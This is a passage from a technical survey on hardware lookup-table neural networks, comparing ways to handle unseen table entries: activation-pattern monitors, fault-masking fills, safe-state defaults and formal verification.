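Ordinary networks have no tables to flag, but a monitor can remember which neurons were active together. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, write the activity of a layer near the output as a string of bits, with 1 for each active neuron. Their monitor works like this:

1. After training, run the training data through the network again. For each class, store the patterns of all images that the network classified correctly.
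2. Keep the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which can check a new pattern with at most one test per neuron.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits.
4. In use, look up each new pattern under the class that the network predicts, and give a warning if it is missing.

Decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in wide layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

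On handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a network that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. Their percentages correspond to these counts per 10,000 images, of which 119 are errors:

| γ | Warnings | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

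With a larger γ, each warning is more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. Even the strictest monitor misses 31% of errors, because those images produce familiar patterns even though the network gets them wrong.

For traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. At γ = 3, 55% of the warnings concerned real errors. The published percentages would fit a sample of only 240 images, in which case the 55% would be six errors among 11 warnings. Both tests used images from the usual source, so they don't show how well the monitor detects a change in the inputs.

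A tolerance that suits a 40-neuron layer is too loose for a small table. With γ = 1, a monitor on the example neuron would accept eight of its ten unseen entries, including 0010, which the trained network reaches when sensor y fails while x is 1 and the other inputs are 0. Counting differing bits also works badly for inputs with several levels. For example, levels 7 and 8 are adjacent, but their binary codes, 0111 and 1000, differ in all four bits.

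*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) changes both features. It can use several bits per neuron to record which interval a value falls in. It also adds every pattern that could arise if a training example's values at an earlier layer shifted by up to a chosen amount, instead of counting bits. Later detectors, which *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) reviews, derive each neuron's threshold from percentiles of its values and don't use decision diagrams.

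Recent monitors mostly look for signs of failure instead of storing every pattern. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts two sets of rules from a network's activations, one for correct classifications and one for incorrect ones. It predicts whether a new answer is correct by checking which set has more matching rules, and reports "uncertain" for a tie. *TERMon* (2026), a hardware monitor for small devices, tracks eight summary numbers, including the average input, the share of inactive neurons in an early layer and the network's confidence. Tracking these numbers takes little hardware, but they can't show whether a particular table has reached an unseen entry.

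The learned monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) takes 15 milliseconds per image and uses 5.2 megabytes of memory. The largest LogicNets circuit for particle jets produces its output in 13 nanoseconds, about a million times faster, so a monitor this slow would finish too late to stop a bad output.

A warning is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that different alerts may need different responses, and that monitors should detect gradual shifts in the data as well as single odd inputs. For lookup tables, a counter could detect gradual shifts by comparing the rate of flags with the Good–Turing estimate. A single flag may come from an oddly drawn digit, while a steady stream of flags suggests a broken sensor.

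### Keeping the trained values

Where freeing unseen entries saves little hardware, engineers can keep the trained values. The larger jet network would then need 61,278 physical tables instead of 58,409, about 5% more, but would give the trained network's answer on every input. The smaller jet network would need 3,299 instead of 2,786, or 18% more. As shares of the uncompressed networks, these differences are the 3% and 12% mentioned above. Engineers could also decide table by table. In TT-SPARSE, freeing the unseen entries removes an average of 12 conditions from a six-input neuron but only 0.2 from a two-input neuron, which is hardly enough to justify changing the smaller neuron's behaviour.

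A compromise is to free entries, compare the filled table with the trained one, and flag only the entries whose values changed. Unchanged entries can't make the circuit behave differently from the trained network. This makes sense only for outputs of several bits, because a circuit that detects a changed 1-bit output can simply invert it to recover the trained value instead of giving a warning.

NullaNet can't list every trained value of a neuron with 100 inputs, but it can compute any one of them. It could therefore run extra images through the trained network, such as distorted copies of the training set, and add the entries they reach to the care set. These images wouldn't need labels, because the trained neurons supply the outputs.

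This remedy also preserves the trained network's mistakes. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments with p and q, the trained value at the missing combination was wrong every time.

### Filling against hardware faults

Many FPGAs store their tables in memory cells that a stray particle can flip. Feng, Jing and colleagues (2011), in *IPF*, found that 40% to 60% of the table bits in their test circuits were don't-cares, and set those bits so that faults would do less damage. This raised the average time to failure by 20% on ten benchmark circuits. The tables and wiring stayed in place, since a physical table takes the same space whatever it holds. In the journal version, Feng, Jing and He (2014) report no penalty in area, power or speed, and a reduction in failure rate up to 37% greater than with the best earlier method of this type. Zukoski, Choudhury and Mohanram (2011), in *Reliability-driven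 don't care assignment for logic synthesis*, had the same aim.

The value of a don't-care can matter after a fault because one wrong bit from an earlier table sends the circuit to a neighbouring entry. If that entry holds the same output as the intended one, the error goes no further. For a free entry v, let v_i be the entry that differs from it only in input i. Let p(v_i) be how often the circuit looks up v_i, and q_i the probability that input i is wrong. Let s(v_i) be +1 if v_i must output 1, −1 if it must output 0, and 0 if it is free too. To mask as many single-bit errors as possible, set v to 1 if

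Σ q_i × p(v_i) × s(v_i) > 0,

and to 0 if the sum is negative. If all inputs are equally unreliable and all seen entries equally common, v copies the majority of its seen neighbours. In the example neuron, entry 0010 has one seen neighbour with output 1 (1010) and one with output 0 (0000), so the vote is tied. If 1010 is three times as common as 0000, entry 0010 should be 1.

This is the best fill for a faulty bit, but it may be the worst one for a new input. In the earlier four-bit parity table, the unseen entry should output 0, but all four of its neighbours hold 1. A fill of 1 is correct if a fault has changed one input bit, because the circuit should have reached one of those neighbours, but it is wrong if the input is genuine. A conventional designer who has proved that genuine inputs cannot reach an entry can ignore them when filling it, but in a neural network they can reach many unseen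 entries.

The fill also doesn't help when a fault flips a seen entry, because every input that addresses this entry then gets the wrong output. *Generation of Efficient Codes for Realizing Boolean Functions in Nanotechnologies* uses free entries to reduce the extra storage that error-correcting codes need. In one example, choosing the right values for four free entries lets the table carry a code with no extra columns of stored bits. The method would still need an efficient way to find such values in general.

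### Safe defaults and unused state codes

Designers of state machines have long had to handle combinations that should never occur. A state machine is a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states, as a traffic light does, and stores the current state as a bit pattern. In a common encoding, exactly one bit is 1, so four bits give four legal patterns and 12 illegal ones. The machine never enters an illegal pattern in normal operation, but a flipped bit can turn 0100 into 0101. If the designer has left the next state after 0101 as a don't-care, the machine may never return to a legal state.

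Writing a recovery step into the design isn't enough, because synthesis tools can remove it. According to Intel's description of its "safe state machine" option, the tools remove the logic for a default state that normal operation can't reach, along with any signal that reports an illegal state. The option adds logic that detects illegal states and returns the machine to its reset state. AMD's *FSM_SAFE_STATE* (2023) describes a similar setting, and another that uses an error-correcting code to repair a single flipped bit. *Understanding Tool Synthesis Behavior and Safe Finite State Machine Design* (2021) compares three synthesis tools and advises designers to check that such protections still work after optimisation, a check that flags on lookup tables also need.

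A reset state is safe because the designer knows what the machine does there. An output of 0 from a hidden neuron has no comparable fixed meaning, since later layers may use it as evidence for any class. A default therefore makes sense mainly at the network's final output, where someone can judge which mistake does less harm. A particle detector could keep every flagged event, though it would then store some worthless ones. An intrusion filter could hold suspicious packets for a slower check, but an attacker could then overload that check by sending strange packets.

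The network could instead pass on an "unknown" value, as some weightless networks do. It would disappear wherever it made no difference. In the earlier example, the third-layer neuron outputs 0 whenever its neighbour g is 0, whether or not the example neuron's output is known. But each 4-bit input would need a 17th value and therefore a fifth bit, so a table with three such inputs would grow from 4,096 entries to 32,768. A separate flag that travels alongside the output needs far fewer resources, although it is also set for unknown values that don't matter.

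### Freeing only what a solver has proved

An engineer who wants smaller tables without changing any answers can free only the entries that provably don't affect the output. For the example neuron, freeing the four unreachable entries shortens the rule from nine conditions to four.

Savings on ordinary circuits vary widely. Mishchenko and Brayton reduced one benchmark circuit from 2,976 literals to 1,741, a saving of 41%, and another from 6,101 to 5,616, a saving of 8%. Their software also made some other simplifications, so these figures are upper limits on what the don't-cares contributed. First-layer tables in a neural network may offer no savings.

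The solver has to redo its proofs after each change to the network. An older method avoids this by finding a smaller group of don't-cares that all neurons can use at once, but it left the first circuit with 2,140 literals instead of 1,741. *Don't cares in synthesis* proves a related limit for hardware design languages. If designers use undefined values without restriction and build a large circuit one part at a time, they can't be sure that the whole is correct.

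A solver can prove that no input to a working circuit reaches a given table entry, but the proof doesn't cover a damaged circuit. A particle can flip a bit and make the circuit read that entry, just as it can put a state machine into an illegal state that is provably unreachable in normal operation.

### Verifying the finished circuit

A solver can also check the circuit after a minimiser has filled the tables. Unlike a test on sample data, a proof covers every possible input, including those that reach unseen entries. But the solver needs a specification to check the circuit against. Cheng and colleagues make this point about neural networks in general, saying that experts first have to state which behaviour would be dangerous.

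The standard check compares the new circuit with the original. A minimised table will often fail this check, because the engineer let the minimiser change some answers. The example network is small enough to check in full, with only 16 possible inputs. The duplicate sensors x and y disagree in eight of them.

| Version of the network | Inputs where it differs from the trained network | Outputs x whenever x = y | Outputs 1 when x ≠ y |
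|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tables | 0 of 16 | Yes | 2 of 8 |
| Second layer reduced to "a" | 2 of 16 | Yes | 0 of 8 |
| Second layer reduced to "c" | 6 of 16 | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| First layer minimised, second reduced to "a" | 4 of 16 | Yes | 4 of 8 |

All four versions pass the test for x = y, even when z and w are both 1, which never happened in training. For x ≠ y, the training data doesn't determine the right output. Suppose the engineer knows that these sensors fail by reading 0, and that missing a real signal is dangerous. The network should then output 1 whenever the sensors disagree. The trained network breaks this requirement on six of the eight inputs where they disagree, while the version that differs most from it meets the requirement on all eight. The engineer could have built the requirement into the table from the start by setting the four entries with a = 0 and c = 1 to 1. Minimisation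 would then give the rule "c", so in this case the safer behaviour needs no extra conditions.

Often nobody knows the right output, but a flag still makes a useful proof possible. Lee and colleagues describe a specification as a function that is 1 if a given output is acceptable for a given input, so several outputs may be acceptable for the same input. For a circuit with a flag, the engineer can require that

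flag = 1, or the output equals the trained network's output,

for every input, and that the flag stays at 0 on all the training data. Without the second condition, a flag that was always 1 would pass. A proof of the first condition on the finished circuit would also show that optimisation hadn't deleted a flag the guarantee depends on. It wouldn't show that the trained network was right.

Verification doesn't increase the circuit's area, but the solver may not finish on a network with tens of thousands of physical tables. If it finishes, its result holds until a person or a fault changes the circuit.

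### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost in area | What the engineer needs to know | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag unseen entries | 25% more storage for a 4-bit output, 100% for a 1-bit output | Which entries training reached | Unfamiliar inputs that pass unnoticed |
| Keep trained values | The savings from free entries, 3–12% of the plain tables in ReducedLUT | The trained neuron's outputs | Answers that differ from the trained network's |
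| Fill against faults | None, if the physical tables are already in place | How often each entry occurs and which inputs are unreliable | Wrong bits from earlier tables |
| Use a safe default | Logic to detect unseen entries, and less freedom for the minimiser | Which final output does least harm | Harmful answers to unfamiliar inputs |
| Free only proved entries | The savings from all other unseen entries | The surrounding network, and any limits on its inputs | Answers that differ from the trained network's |
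| Verify the circuit | None | What counts as an acceptable output | Design errors on any possible input |

Flags and verification work whatever values the unseen entries hold, but the other remedies can require different values for the same entry. Entry 0010 of the example neuron holds 0 if the engineer keeps the trained value and 1 if the network must fire when the sensors disagree. If the engineer wants to mask faulty bits, the value depends on whether 1010 or 0000 occurs more often and on whether input a or input c is less reliable.
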